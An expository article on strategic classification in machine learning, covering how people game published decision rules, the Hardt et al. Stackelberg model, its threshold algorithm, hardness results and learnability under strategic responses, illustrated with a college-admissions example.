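# Strategic classification and strategic data sources in machine learning

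## What strategic classification is and the concepts it uses

Strategic classification is the area of machine learning that studies people who know something about the model that scores them and spend money or effort to change the data it uses, so that they get a better result. Lenders, colleges and email services all sort cases with rules learned from past data, and these rules work only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The field takes its name from *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), which opens with the example of the number of books in a family's home. That number predicts how well a child does at school, so a college might want to use it to choose students. But books are cheap, so parents who learn that the number counts can buy books that nobody will read.

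Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, surveyed more than 70,000 people in 27 nations and found that children from homes with many books got three more years of schooling than children from homes with none, regardless of their parents' education, occupation and class. They treated the books as a sign of a household where people read, and in Australia, where they had data on both, owning books and reading correlated at 0.64. They also saw the low price of books as an advantage, because it meant that a home library reflected a family's tastes more than its income. But the low price also makes the measure easy to fake. The survey respondents were recalling the home they lived in at 14 and had nothing to gain from exaggerating. A college that asked applicants the same question could not expect the same answers, because applicants would have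 a reason to exaggerate.

### The terms

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here nearly always "accept" and "reject". It works from features, the recorded facts about a person, such as income or number of books. Its purpose is to predict a label, the true answer for that person: whether the borrower will repay, whether the student will do well. The decision maker is the party that chooses the rule. An agent is the person or organisation that the rule scores. (Papers in the field use other names for the pair; Hardt and colleagues call them Jury and Contestant.)

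Agents can change their features, but doing so has a manipulation cost, which may be money, time, effort, or the sales a spammer loses by toning down a message. An agent's best response to a rule is the set of features y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is the benefit of showing features y and c(x, y) is the cost of changing to them from the agent's true features x. An agent the rule already accepts therefore changes nothing, while a rejected agent finds the lowest-cost features that the rule would accept and adopts them only if that cost is less than the benefit of acceptance.

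A decision maker who foresees how agents will respond can take this into account when choosing the rule. The interaction is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other then responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the decision maker commits to the best rule given the agents' best responses, and the agents respond accordingly. The founding paper defines the best rule as the most accurate one, and it measures accuracy against people as they were before they changed anything.

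Gaming means changing features without changing the quality that the decision maker wants to predict, while improvement means changing features in a way that also raises that quality. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts a student who switches schools for a better class ranking with one who studies more. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) expresses the difference as a counterfactual about what a person's label would have been had she changed her features from x to x′. The change is improvement if the label would have risen, and gaming if only the prediction would have risen.

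Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement depends on cause and effect, which data alone may not reveal. Books are an awkward case because buying them would be partly improvement if children did read the ones in the attic. Evans and colleagues doubted that having books within reach does much by itself, and pointed to the dust on school library shelves.

The founding model leaves out improvement by holding every label fixed. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calls that assumption "often too restrictive", and much recent work drops it. Rosenfeld's conference tutorial *Strategic ML* (2024) lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard set-up, including that the rule is public, everyone faces the same known costs, agents respond rationally and independently of one another, and the game lasts a single round.

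### A threshold example

A college gives each applicant a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants at 0.5 or above are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit without making the applicant a better student. No applicant will raise their score by more than 0.2, because doing so would cost more than admission is worth.

If the college ignores this and sets its threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.3 or above gets in. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to exactly 0.5, and the college misjudges 20% of the population. With a threshold of 0.7, only people who start at 0.5 or above find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the college misjudges nobody.

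| Threshold | Lowest true score that gets in | Share misjudged | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | unqualified people admitted |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | unqualified people admitted |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 10% | qualified people rejected |

The threshold of 0.7 is the Stackelberg equilibrium of this small game, but it does not reduce gaming. Under either 0.5 or 0.7, a fifth of the population pays to move, and the average payment is 0.5. The payers are all unqualified at 0.5 and all qualified at 0.7. The college's accuracy at 0.7 therefore depends on payments by applicants it wanted to admit anyway. For example, an applicant with a true score of 0.55 should pass without paying but has to spend 0.75.

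Perfect accuracy also depends on everyone having the same costs. Suppose raising a score costs half the applicants 10 per unit, so they raise their scores by at most 0.1. The ideal threshold is 0.6 for them and 0.7 for the others. If the college cannot see who faces which cost, it has to use one threshold for everyone, which will misjudge at least 5% of applicants.

The conclusion changes again if the higher scores reflect real improvement, say because applicants study. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 studies and becomes qualified, and nobody is misjudged. A threshold of 0.7 also misjudges nobody, but applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 don't study because the threshold is too far above their scores. The stricter threshold, which corrected for gaming, therefore results in fewer qualified applicants when the improvement is real.

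### Where the idea came from

Of the ideas that preceded strategic classification, Goodhart's law is the most loosely related. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy and the tendency of statistical regularities to collapse when the authorities rely on them. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper by Goodhart in the volumes of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Taken literally, the law implies that a public classifier soon becomes useless, and Hardt and colleagues cite it as the concern their model is meant to examine. In the threshold example, a fifth of applicants inflate their scores, but the college can still interpret the scores because it knows by how much they are inflated. This suggests a milder conclusion, that a measure loses its value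 to the extent that the decision maker cannot foresee the inflation or cannot tell inflated scores from honest ones.

Economists had a model of costly self-presentation before Goodhart's paper. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant is and must rely on what they can see. Applicants cannot change some observable traits, such as race or age, but they can change others, such as education, at a cost. Spence called the changeable traits signals. In the paper's main example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2. An employer believes that anyone with at least y* units belongs to the more productive group, and so pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers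 get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so the employer's belief leads workers to make choices that confirm it.

Education in this example makes nobody more productive, so in the terms used here it is gaming. The employer can still use it to identify the productive workers perfectly, because it costs them less to acquire. Spence held that a signal can keep distinguishing people only if its cost falls as the quality rises. The threshold example satisfies that condition, since reaching 0.7 costs 0.75 from a true score of 0.55 and 1.25 from 0.45. The waste also appears in Spence's model, where the employer learns nothing new when y* rises from 1.1 to 1.9 and the productive workers are worse off. Spence thought the same analysis would fit admissions and consumer credit, now two of the standard examples in strategic classification.

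Computer scientists came to the problem through spam. Early filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game. The adversary can alter only the malicious messages, each feature it changes has a cost, and it looks for the lowest-cost disguise that gets a message past the filter. It gives up when the cost exceeds the gain, for example when the disguised message would no longer sell the product. This is already a best response in the sense defined above. The classifier then adjusts for the expected disguises, and in the spam experiments this could do far better than a filter trained in the usual way.

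In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) describe a game in which the learner commits to a model first and the senders then change their messages in response. Earlier work had often let both sides choose at the same time, which makes sense only if the spammer knows nothing about the filter. A real spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Hardt and colleagues also had the learner move first, but they replaced the spammer with applicants of varying quality and proved conditions under which a decision maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule.

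### How gaming differs from an attack

Adversarial learning, a large neighbouring field, studies small changes to an input that an attacker designs to make a classifier fail. Its usual model is a zero-sum game, in which every loss for the classifier is a gain for the attacker. Hardt and colleagues thought this model fit college admissions poorly, because the student and the college both gain when a good college admits a good student. They classed Dalvi and colleagues' model as zero-sum, which is a little unfair, since that paper gives each side its own payoffs. Brückner and Scheffer had already argued that even criminals don't fit the zero-sum model, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants.

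Suppose the applicants in the threshold example are replaced by an attacker who can shift anyone's score by up to 0.2 in either direction and wants only to cause mistakes. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can't lift any unqualified person over the threshold but can push every qualified person who scores between 0.5 and 0.9 below it. The college then misjudges 40% of the population, and no other threshold does better. Real applicants never lower their own scores, so the college can classify everyone correctly even though scores can still move by 0.2. A decision maker who prepares for an enemy when the other side is merely self-interested therefore loses accuracy unnecessarily. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) bases a training method on the principle that a model should include even rough knowledge of what the opponent wants.

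Interests can also coincide completely. The users of a recommendation system want correct predictions, as does its operator, and *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes such settings, in which strategic behaviour helps both. Admissions and lending lie in between. In the college example, only the qualified half of the applicants want what the college wants.

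### Decision-time inputs and training data

So far we have covered what agents do once a rule is in place, but people can also act strategically when they supply the data used to train it. A worker paid to label examples may guess to save effort, and a patient may withhold a record for privacy. Someone who will be subject to the model may distort their answers to shift it in their favour. The college example leaves this out by assuming that the college learned from honest records that 0.5 marks a qualified student. Clean input data is another of the assumptions on Rosenfeld's list.

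An applicant who games a fixed rule changes only the decision about that applicant, but these strategic data sources can change the rule for everyone by supplying false training examples. The remedies also differ, because a decision maker can anticipate gaming by shifting a threshold, while bad training data distort the estimate of where that threshold should be. Podimata therefore treats agents who alter labels as outside the survey's scope, and the two literatures have developed largely separately. The two problems can still occur together in practice, as when a lender retrains on last year's applications, whose features applicants may have altered.

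### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs show what follows from stated assumptions. For example, the 0.7 threshold is certainly the best one if all applicants know the rule, share one cost and respond optimally, but a proof cannot show whether real applicants do so. Simulations usually combine features from real data sets with behaviour written by the researchers, which is why Rosenfeld calls the field's experiments "semi-synthetic". They can test whether a method still works with messy data or a wrong guess about costs, as Hardt and colleagues did with spam from a Brazilian social network, but not whether real people would behave as the simulated agents do. Experiments with human participants can measure how much people change their features when the experimenter sets the costs and knows each person's true quality, though the stakes are usually small. Observations of deployed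 systems involve real stakes and can show that features shifted after a rule was introduced, but they seldom include people's true quality or costs. Without those, it is hard to tell how much of the shift was gaming and how much was improvement.

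## The founding model: a published rule and applicants who respond

Hardt and colleagues model strategic classification as a game between Jury, the decision maker, and Contestant, who represents all the agents. The game has a population X of possible feature sets, a probability distribution D over X, and a cost c(x, y) for moving from x to y. A true classifier h labels each x as +1 (qualified) or −1 (unqualified). Jury publishes a classifier f, which also assigns +1 or −1 to every point. Contestant then chooses a response Δ, which moves each x to some point Δ(x), possibly x itself.

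Jury's payoff is the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), meaning that the decision on the features an applicant shows matches the true label of the applicant's original features. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). The costs enter only Contestant's payoff, so a rule that raises applicants' costs does not in itself lower Jury's payoff. The strategic maximum is Jury's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

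Acceptance raises an agent's outcome from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A rejected agent therefore moves only if some accepted point costs less than 2 to reach. At a cost of exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that it does not move. The gain is 2 only because the labels are −1 and +1. In the college example, where admission was worth 1 and a unit of score cost 5, doubling both numbers changes nobody's behaviour.

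If Jury knows h and D completely, the only difficulty is anticipating how applicants will respond to the rule. In the more realistic version, Jury knows the cost function but sees h only on a sample of labelled examples from D, which show people's features before they respond to any rule. Hardt and colleagues call a learning method strategy-robust if its payoff is within ε of the strategic maximum with probability at least 1 − δ.

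### Separable costs and the single threshold

A cost function is separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c2(y) − c1(x)),

where c1 gives a value to the starting point and c2 gives a value to the end point. Every value that c1 takes must also be a value of c2, which guarantees that each agent has at least one option that costs nothing. In the simplest case c1 and c2 are the same function, the price of being in a given state. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of 50 books.

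For any classifier f, let s be the lowest value of c2 among the points f accepts. An agent at x can get in at a cost below 2 exactly when s − c1(x) < 2, or equivalently when c1(x) > s − 2. So f affects who gets in only through s. The rule "accept every point with c2 of at least s" has the same lowest accepted value, so exactly the same agents pass it. Jury can therefore consider only rules of this form and look for the best s.

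For example, suppose a college accepts only three profiles, which cost 5, 7 and 9 to build from scratch, and an applicant pays only for what she lacks. An applicant whose features are worth 3.5 pays 1.5 to match the cheapest profile. One whose features are worth 2.5 would have to pay 2.5, so she doesn't switch. An applicant whose features are worth 8 but match none of the three profiles switches to the cheapest one for free. The college would admit the same people if it accepted everyone whose features are worth at least 5.

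The argument relies on the free switch. Under a separable cost, moving down costs nothing, and neither does swapping one feature for another of equal cost. Hiding books is free, but an applicant can't usually trade a language certificate for a sports record. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) identifies the same weakness in linear costs, where c(x, y) = max(0, α·(y − x)) for a list of weights α. Because such costs make some moves free, testing a classifier on them gives unstable results.

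With linear costs, Jury's rule weights each feature in proportion to how much it costs to fake, as given by the cost coefficients α, and the data determine only the cut-off. A feature that costs nothing to fake gets zero weight, however well it predicts the label in unmanipulated data.

### The algorithm and why it works

The algorithm takes m labelled examples and a description of the cost function, and it has four steps:

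1. For each example x_i, compute its starting value t_i = c1(x_i).
2. Find s_i, the largest value of c2 between t_i and t_i + 2. This is the highest threshold that the person could be willing to reach. Add one more candidate, an infinite threshold that rejects everybody.
3. For each candidate s, count the examples on which the rule would go wrong after people respond. The rule lets in those with c1(x) of at least s − 2, so compare that group with the true labels.
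4. Publish the rule "accept if c2 is at least s" for the candidate with the fewest errors.

Suppose the college from the earlier example doesn't know that 0.5 marks a qualified applicant but has a sample of six people, with true scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The last three are qualified. Each candidate threshold is 0.2 above a sampled score, capped at 1.

| Sampled score | Candidate threshold | Sampled people who get in | Errors in the sample |
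|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| none | reject everybody | 0 | 3 |

The algorithm picks 0.75. (For the applicant at 0.55, the cost of reaching it is exactly 2, which creates a tie. The proof assumes such ties don't occur.) The best threshold for the whole population is 0.7, so the college wrongly rejects people between 0.5 and 0.55, who make up 5% of applicants. A larger sample would leave a smaller gap around 0.5 and so a smaller error.

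The replacement argument above is the first half of the proof. The second half shows that a sample is enough to find a good threshold. As the threshold rises, the number of errors in the sample changes only when a sampled person stops being accepted, so checking m + 1 candidates covers every possible threshold. Hardt and colleagues then use a standard result from learning theory to show that, in a large enough sample, the measured error of every threshold is within ε/2 of its true error. The threshold with the fewest errors in the sample is therefore at most ε worse than the best one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their condition requires about 400,000 examples. The number is this large mostly because the proof uses loose constants, since the task is only to place one threshold on a line.

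### Efficiency on problems that are hard to learn

A concept class is a set of rules that might contain the true one. For some concept classes, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a good rule, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. The algorithm remains efficient even when h comes from such a class. Hardt and colleagues explain that Contestant's moves "smooth out" the intractability. People who can easily pass for one another end up with the same decision, so the fine detail that makes h hard to compute doesn't help Jury.

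This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it is relative to the strategic maximum, which can be low. Suppose a child does well at school exactly when the number of books at home is even, and half of all homes have an even number. Any family can hide a book with no effort. A college that knows the pattern perfectly can still do little better than a coin toss, and the algorithm will quickly find a rule that is about as good.

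The number of examples Jury needs for a single target h does not depend on h. If Jury wants to reuse one sample for many targets, it needs more examples for a richer concept class, but the computation stays easy. Hardt and colleagues give the example of an admissions board that first predicts academic success and later has to recruit for the basketball team.

### Several routes to acceptance

Applicants often have more than one way to change their features, such as buying books or paying a tutor, and choose the cheapest. Hardt and colleagues model this with a cost that is the minimum of k separable costs. Jury's best rule then has k thresholds, one for each route, and accepts only points that clear all of them. An applicant can still get in if a single route leads to an accepted point within a cost of 2.

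The algorithm now has to try every combination of thresholds, so with m examples and k routes its running time grows as m^k, which is exponential in k. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations for two routes and about 10^15 for five. The number of examples the algorithm needs grows much more slowly.

Every cost function on a finite population is a minimum of separable costs, so in principle the method applies to any of them. But the general construction uses one separable cost for every pair of points in the population, which makes k, the number of separable costs, far too large for the method to be practical. Fewer separable costs can approximate the cost function if every point is close to some point in a small set. Hardt and colleagues suspected that the running time has to be exponential in k, but left the question open.

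### Why general costs are hard

A cost function is a metric if it behaves like distance, meaning that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Hardt and colleagues proved that for metrics it is NP-hard to approximate the strategic maximum with an error below 1/|X|^η, for a constant η > 0, even if Jury knows the true label of every point. No efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This error bound shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always gets within, say, 1% of the maximum.

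The proof translates 3SAT, a classic hard problem, into a choice of classifier. A 3SAT formula has m clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations), and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Such an assignment exists exactly when one can pick a literal from each clause so that no two contradict each other.

In the translation, distinct points lie either 1.5 apart, which is close enough to move, or 2.5 apart, which is too far. The population has four groups:

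- For each pair of clauses, there is a group of qualified people with weight 2K, where K is a large number.
- Close to all of these qualified people is an enormous unqualified crowd. If Jury accepts any of the qualified points directly, the crowd moves in too, so Jury can't afford to.
- For each pair of compatible literals from two different clauses, there is a stepping stone of negligible weight. If Jury accepts it, the qualified people for that pair of clauses can move there and get in.
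- For each literal in each clause, there is a group of unqualified people with weight K(m − 1 − 1/m). They can move to any stepping stone that uses their literal.

With three clauses, accepting one stepping stone gains 2K but lets in two unqualified groups with a weight of 5K/3 each, for a net loss. Accepting stepping stones produces a net gain only if the same few literals serve all the pairs. If Jury can pick one literal per clause with no contradictions, three stepping stones bring in 6K of qualified people and only 5K of unqualified ones. Jury then beats the policy of rejecting everybody by about K, but it can't beat that policy at all if the formula has no satisfying assignment. Anyone who could compute the strategic maximum closely enough to distinguish these two cases could therefore solve 3SAT.

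Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even finding a rule that no small change can improve is hard in the worst case. They call a classifier a local optimum if changing its decision on any single point would not raise Jury's payoff. Finding one is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of local search problems with no known efficient solution, and this again holds for metrics. These worst-case results concern artificial populations and don't show that the problem is hard on typical lending or admissions data.

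### Does Jury know the costs?

In the founding model, Jury knows the cost function, which determines everything about the rule except the cut-off. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object that much of the trouble with Goodhart's law comes from not knowing how people will respond. They studied linear rules with distance-like costs. For any two cost functions that weight the features differently, they constructed a population on which a perfect rule exists under each cost, but a rule that is perfect under one is no better than a coin toss under the other.

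The effect of a wrong cost estimate depends on how applicants' scores are distributed. Suppose the college wants to admit applicants whose original scores are at least 0.5, and sets its threshold at 0.7 because it believes that raising a score costs 5 per unit. If the cost is really 4, applicants can raise their scores by 0.25, and everyone from 0.45 upwards gets in. The college misjudges only 5% of applicants if scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, but it misjudges most of them if most scores lie between 0.45 and 0.5. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm with wrong costs in their spam experiment, but a test on one data set can't rule out such cases.

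Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error over a set of plausible costs, and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, assume instead that the decision maker knows only a family of graphs, one of which correctly describes which applicants can pass for which others. Other researchers let the decision maker learn how applicants respond by deploying one rule after another, which a regulator with only one attempt cannot do.

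### Does everyone face the same costs and stakes?

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan criticised models that treat all agents as equally able to manipulate, because in practice this ability depends on social circumstances as well as on how much a person wants to be accepted. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) gave each of G groups its own separable cost. Under an extra condition on how the costs relate, the single threshold becomes G thresholds, and the running time grows as n^G for n examples. The condition holds, for instance, when the same change costs some groups more than others.

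That approach still requires the decision maker to know each group's costs. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) drops this requirement and lets the ability to manipulate vary from person to person. Its example is a college that can't know how many times each student can afford to retake an admissions test.

People may also differ in how much they want to be accepted. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent place its own value on acceptance, which can be negative. The paper mentions workers without paid leave who preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test. With separable costs, the decision maker can still learn a good rule from a limited sample. But for linear rules and distance-like costs, finding the best rule on a sample is NP-hard in general, though it remains tractable when every unqualified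 agent wants acceptance more than any qualified agent does.

### Do agents know the rule and respond exactly?

In the founding model, Contestant sees the rule f before moving, but Podimata notes that real applicants seldom have full information about the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), agents start with beliefs about which rule is in force, and the decision maker can narrow these down by announcing a set of rules that includes the true one. Choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even if every possible rule is a single threshold. The one-dimensional problem is therefore easy in the founding model partly because Contestant knows the rule.

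If applicants best-respond exactly, the distribution of scores should also have abrupt jumps. With a threshold of 0.7 in the college example, a fifth of all applicants would end up with a score of exactly 0.7, and nobody would score between 0.5 and 0.7. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that such jumps often don't appear in real data. They propose a model in which agents respond to a slightly noisy version of the rule, which spreads out their moves.

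*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the best response with a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. Podimata describes a more cautious method, by Chen and colleagues, that assumes nothing about agents' motives and needs only a limit on how far they can move.

### Do labels stay fixed?

To drop the assumption of fixed labels, the decision maker needs to know which changes have real effects, in addition to having a new formula for Jury's payoff. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* proves that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem. It proves a similar result for designing cost functions that meet the requirements of earlier work, so keeping the labels fixed does not avoid causal questions altogether.

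*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* handles the problem by assuming that the relationship between features and labels in the original data still holds after people change their features. In the book example, a child whose parents fill the attic with books would have the same chance of doing well as a child who grew up with that many books. The founding model assumes that buying the books has no effect on the child's chances. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be estimated from data collected before anyone had a reason to buy books.

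## How much data it takes to learn when people respond

With separable costs, the decision maker only has to set one threshold. With other costs, it may have to choose from a much larger and more varied class of rules. That takes more data, because some bad rule in such a class is likely to fit a small sample by luck.

### VC dimension before and after people respond

Learning theory measures the variety of a class of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a group of people if, for every way of splitting the group into accepted and rejected, some rule in the class produces that split. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class can shatter. Thresholds on one score have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A class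 is learnable if a sample of some fixed size is enough, for any population, to find a rule that is probably almost as good as the best in the class. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The sample size needed then grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the extra error the decision maker will tolerate.

Once people respond to a published rule, applying it to their original features no longer shows who gets in. Sundaram and colleagues therefore defined the strategic VC dimension by the outcomes after people respond. It is the size of the largest group that the rules can split in every possible way into people who get in and people who don't. They proved that the usual sample size is still enough if this number replaces the ordinary VC dimension, d.

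Under separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any class of rules. If everyone values acceptance equally, as in the founding model, every rule accepts the same people as some single threshold, so the dimension is at most 1. If people value acceptance differently, and some want to avoid it, at least two people in any group of three want the same outcome. One of those two is willing to move to every point that the other is, so one split of the pair is impossible. The proof excludes people who are indifferent, because they never move, and for a group of them the strategic VC dimension equals the ordinary one.

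Linear rules also remain easy to learn if the cost is a norm (a distance-like cost) that is the same for everyone. With m features, their strategic VC dimension is m + 1, the same as without gaming. A person's response has the same effect as adding an amount to their score that depends only on how much they value acceptance.

But if each person has their own norm, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, even when everyone values acceptance equally. The proof puts n people at the centre of a circle and marks a point on the circle for each of their 2^n subgroups. Person i can move anywhere inside a polygon whose corners are the marked points of the subgroups that include i, and their mirror images. A line can separate any one marked point from all the others, so a rule that accepts only what lies beyond that line admits exactly the members of that point's subgroup.

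Differences in how much people want acceptance can make other kinds of rules similarly hard to learn. In another construction by Sundaram and colleagues, each rule accepts a single point, and there is one point for every subgroup that can be formed from n people. Person i values acceptance at i. Reaching a subgroup's point costs person i exactly i if they belong to the subgroup and i + 1 if they don't, so only members move. This class of rules has an ordinary VC dimension of 1 and a strategic VC dimension of n.

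### Manipulation graphs

A manipulation graph shows which changes people can make to their features, but not how difficult or expensive each change is. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from x to x′ means that a person with features x can change them to x′ and would do so to be accepted. Cohen and colleagues credit the idea to Zhang and Conitzer. The important number is k, the largest number of arrows leaving any node, which is the most alternatives that anyone has.

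Cohen and colleagues proved that a class with VC dimension d has a strategic VC dimension of at most about d log(kd). So every learnable class stays learnable when k is finite, and the sample has to grow only with the logarithm of k. They also constructed classes whose strategic VC dimension is at least d log k, so the factor of log k is sometimes unavoidable.

Counting the possible labelings shows why the increase is so small. Suppose the class has VC dimension d = 1 and each person can switch to 1,000 other profiles. Fourteen people then have at most 14,014 profiles between them, including their own. A class with VC dimension 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways, so it can label these profiles in at most 14,015 ways. Shattering 14 people takes 2^14, or 16,384, different outcomes, so the class can't shatter them.

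These bounds assume that the decision maker knows the arrows. If it knows only a family of possible graphs, Cohen and colleagues have it publish, for each person in the training sample, a rule that accepts every profile except that person's own. The person has to move to be accepted, and the move reveals one arrow. The decision maker then looks for pairs of a graph and a rule, where the graph allows every observed move and the rule makes no mistakes on the sample under that graph. It picks the pair whose graph gives the sampled people the fewest alternatives, because observed moves can't contradict a graph for having too many arrows. This method needs extra examples in proportion to k times the logarithm of the number of candidate graphs, and it assumes that people choose at random among the profiles open to them. A lender could hardly learn this way, since it would have to approve almost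 everyone in the training sample.

### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. They constructed a class of rules on the number line with a VC dimension of 1, the smallest value at which there is anything to learn. If everyone can move by up to some fixed distance, the strategic VC dimension becomes infinite, and no sample is large enough.

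For example, three people stand at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓. Each of their eight subgroups gets a decimal tag whose digits show who belongs to it, so the subgroup of the first and third person has the tag 0.101. The rule for that subgroup accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101. The first and third person can each reach one of these, and the second can reach neither. The eight rules produce all eight splits, so they shatter the three people. But no two rules accept the same point, so without gaming the class can't shatter even two points. The construction works for any number of people, and the full proof places copies at different scales along the line to cover every moving distance.

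The two results differ in k, the number of points a person can reach. With n people, each person belongs to half of the 2^n subgroups and needs a separate reachable point for each of them, so 14 people need 8,192 points each. An interval of the number line contains infinitely many points, so k is infinite and Cohen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. They had warned that without a limit on k, even extremely easy classes can become unlearnable.

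Recorded features usually have limited precision, which makes k finite. If a lender records income to the nearest dollar and borrowers can shift it by up to $5,000 in either direction, k is 10,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 13. With five such features, k is about 10^20, but the logarithm is only about 66. The data requirement may become large, but it stays finite. Also, no lender would publish Filmus and colleagues' rules, because the rules accept a few isolated points and encode a list of names in the decimals.

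Filmus and colleagues restore learnability without limiting k by requiring that a fixed formula describe the rules and another describe the possible moves. These formulas can use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Individual rules differ only in the values of a fixed number of parameters. A person gets in exactly when there exists a point that they can reach and the rule accepts, so a formula of the same kind describes who gets in. On the line, any set described by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals, which rules out an endless supply of coded tags.

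The condition covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed design. It also allows some costs that vary from person to person, such as a limit on movement that depends on one of the person's features. Sundaram and colleagues' polygons don't meet the condition because each person's polygon is designed separately, with no common formula for them all. Periodic functions such as the sine and rounding down to a whole number also fall outside it, and rounding alone is enough to bring the problem back.

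For formulas that use only polynomials and no "there exists" or "for all", the strategic VC dimension has an explicit bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters and in proportion to the number of features. For the most general formulas, the proof shows that some finite sample is enough but gives no way to calculate its size.

### What no rule can achieve

Learnability guarantees only that the decision maker will find a rule close to the best in its class, and even the best rule may be poor. When people don't respond to the rule, neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can match practically any boundary between qualified and unqualified people as closely as one likes. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) found that neural networks lose this property when people do respond.

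Suppose applicants are spread evenly over a map whose two directions represent two features, and each applicant can move by up to 1 km. If a rule accepts a spot, everyone within 1 km of it gets in, so the people admitted always fill one or more discs with a radius of 1 km, which may overlap. Now suppose the qualified applicants fill a single circle with a radius of 0.5 km, surrounded by unqualified applicants. A rule that admits any qualified applicant must admit a whole disc, which has four times the circle's area. At least three-quarters of the people it admits are then unqualified, so rejecting everybody produces fewer mistakes. A larger network or more data can't help, because the limit comes from how people move and applies to every kind of rule.

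The reverse case causes no problem. If a pocket of unqualified applicants with a radius of 0.5 km lies among qualified ones, the rule can refuse every spot within 1.5 km of the pocket's centre. Nobody inside the pocket can then reach an accepted spot, but everyone outside it can. So when people game the rule, the decision maker can't pick out small groups or thin strips of qualified people, but can still exclude equally small groups of unqualified ones. A single threshold on one score avoids the problem because the qualified people all lie on one side of it.

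### Learning from one applicant at a time

So far the decision maker has had a sample to learn from before its mistakes counted. A lender or an email provider often has to decide on each case as it arrives, and every new rule changes how the next person behaves. Researchers measure performance in this setting by regret, the decision maker's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Ordinary regret applies the fixed rule to the features that people actually showed. Stackelberg regret takes into account that people would have responded differently to the fixed rule:

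Σ loss(f_t, responses to f_t) − min over f of Σ loss(f, responses to f),

where f_t is the rule in round t.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) showed that a learner can have low ordinary regret but high Stackelberg regret. In a variant of the college example, suppose 60% of applicants are qualified, with a true score of 0.5, and the other 40% are unqualified, with a true score of 0.4. Admission is again worth 1, and raising a score costs 5 per unit. If the college keeps its threshold at 0.5, everyone shows a score of 0.5 and gets in, so 40% of decisions are wrong. No other threshold would have done better on those identical scores, so ordinary regret is zero. But a threshold of 0.65 would have made no mistakes, because reaching it costs qualified applicants 0.75 and the others 1.25. Stackelberg regret therefore grows by 0.4 per applicant while the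 college keeps its threshold at 0.5.

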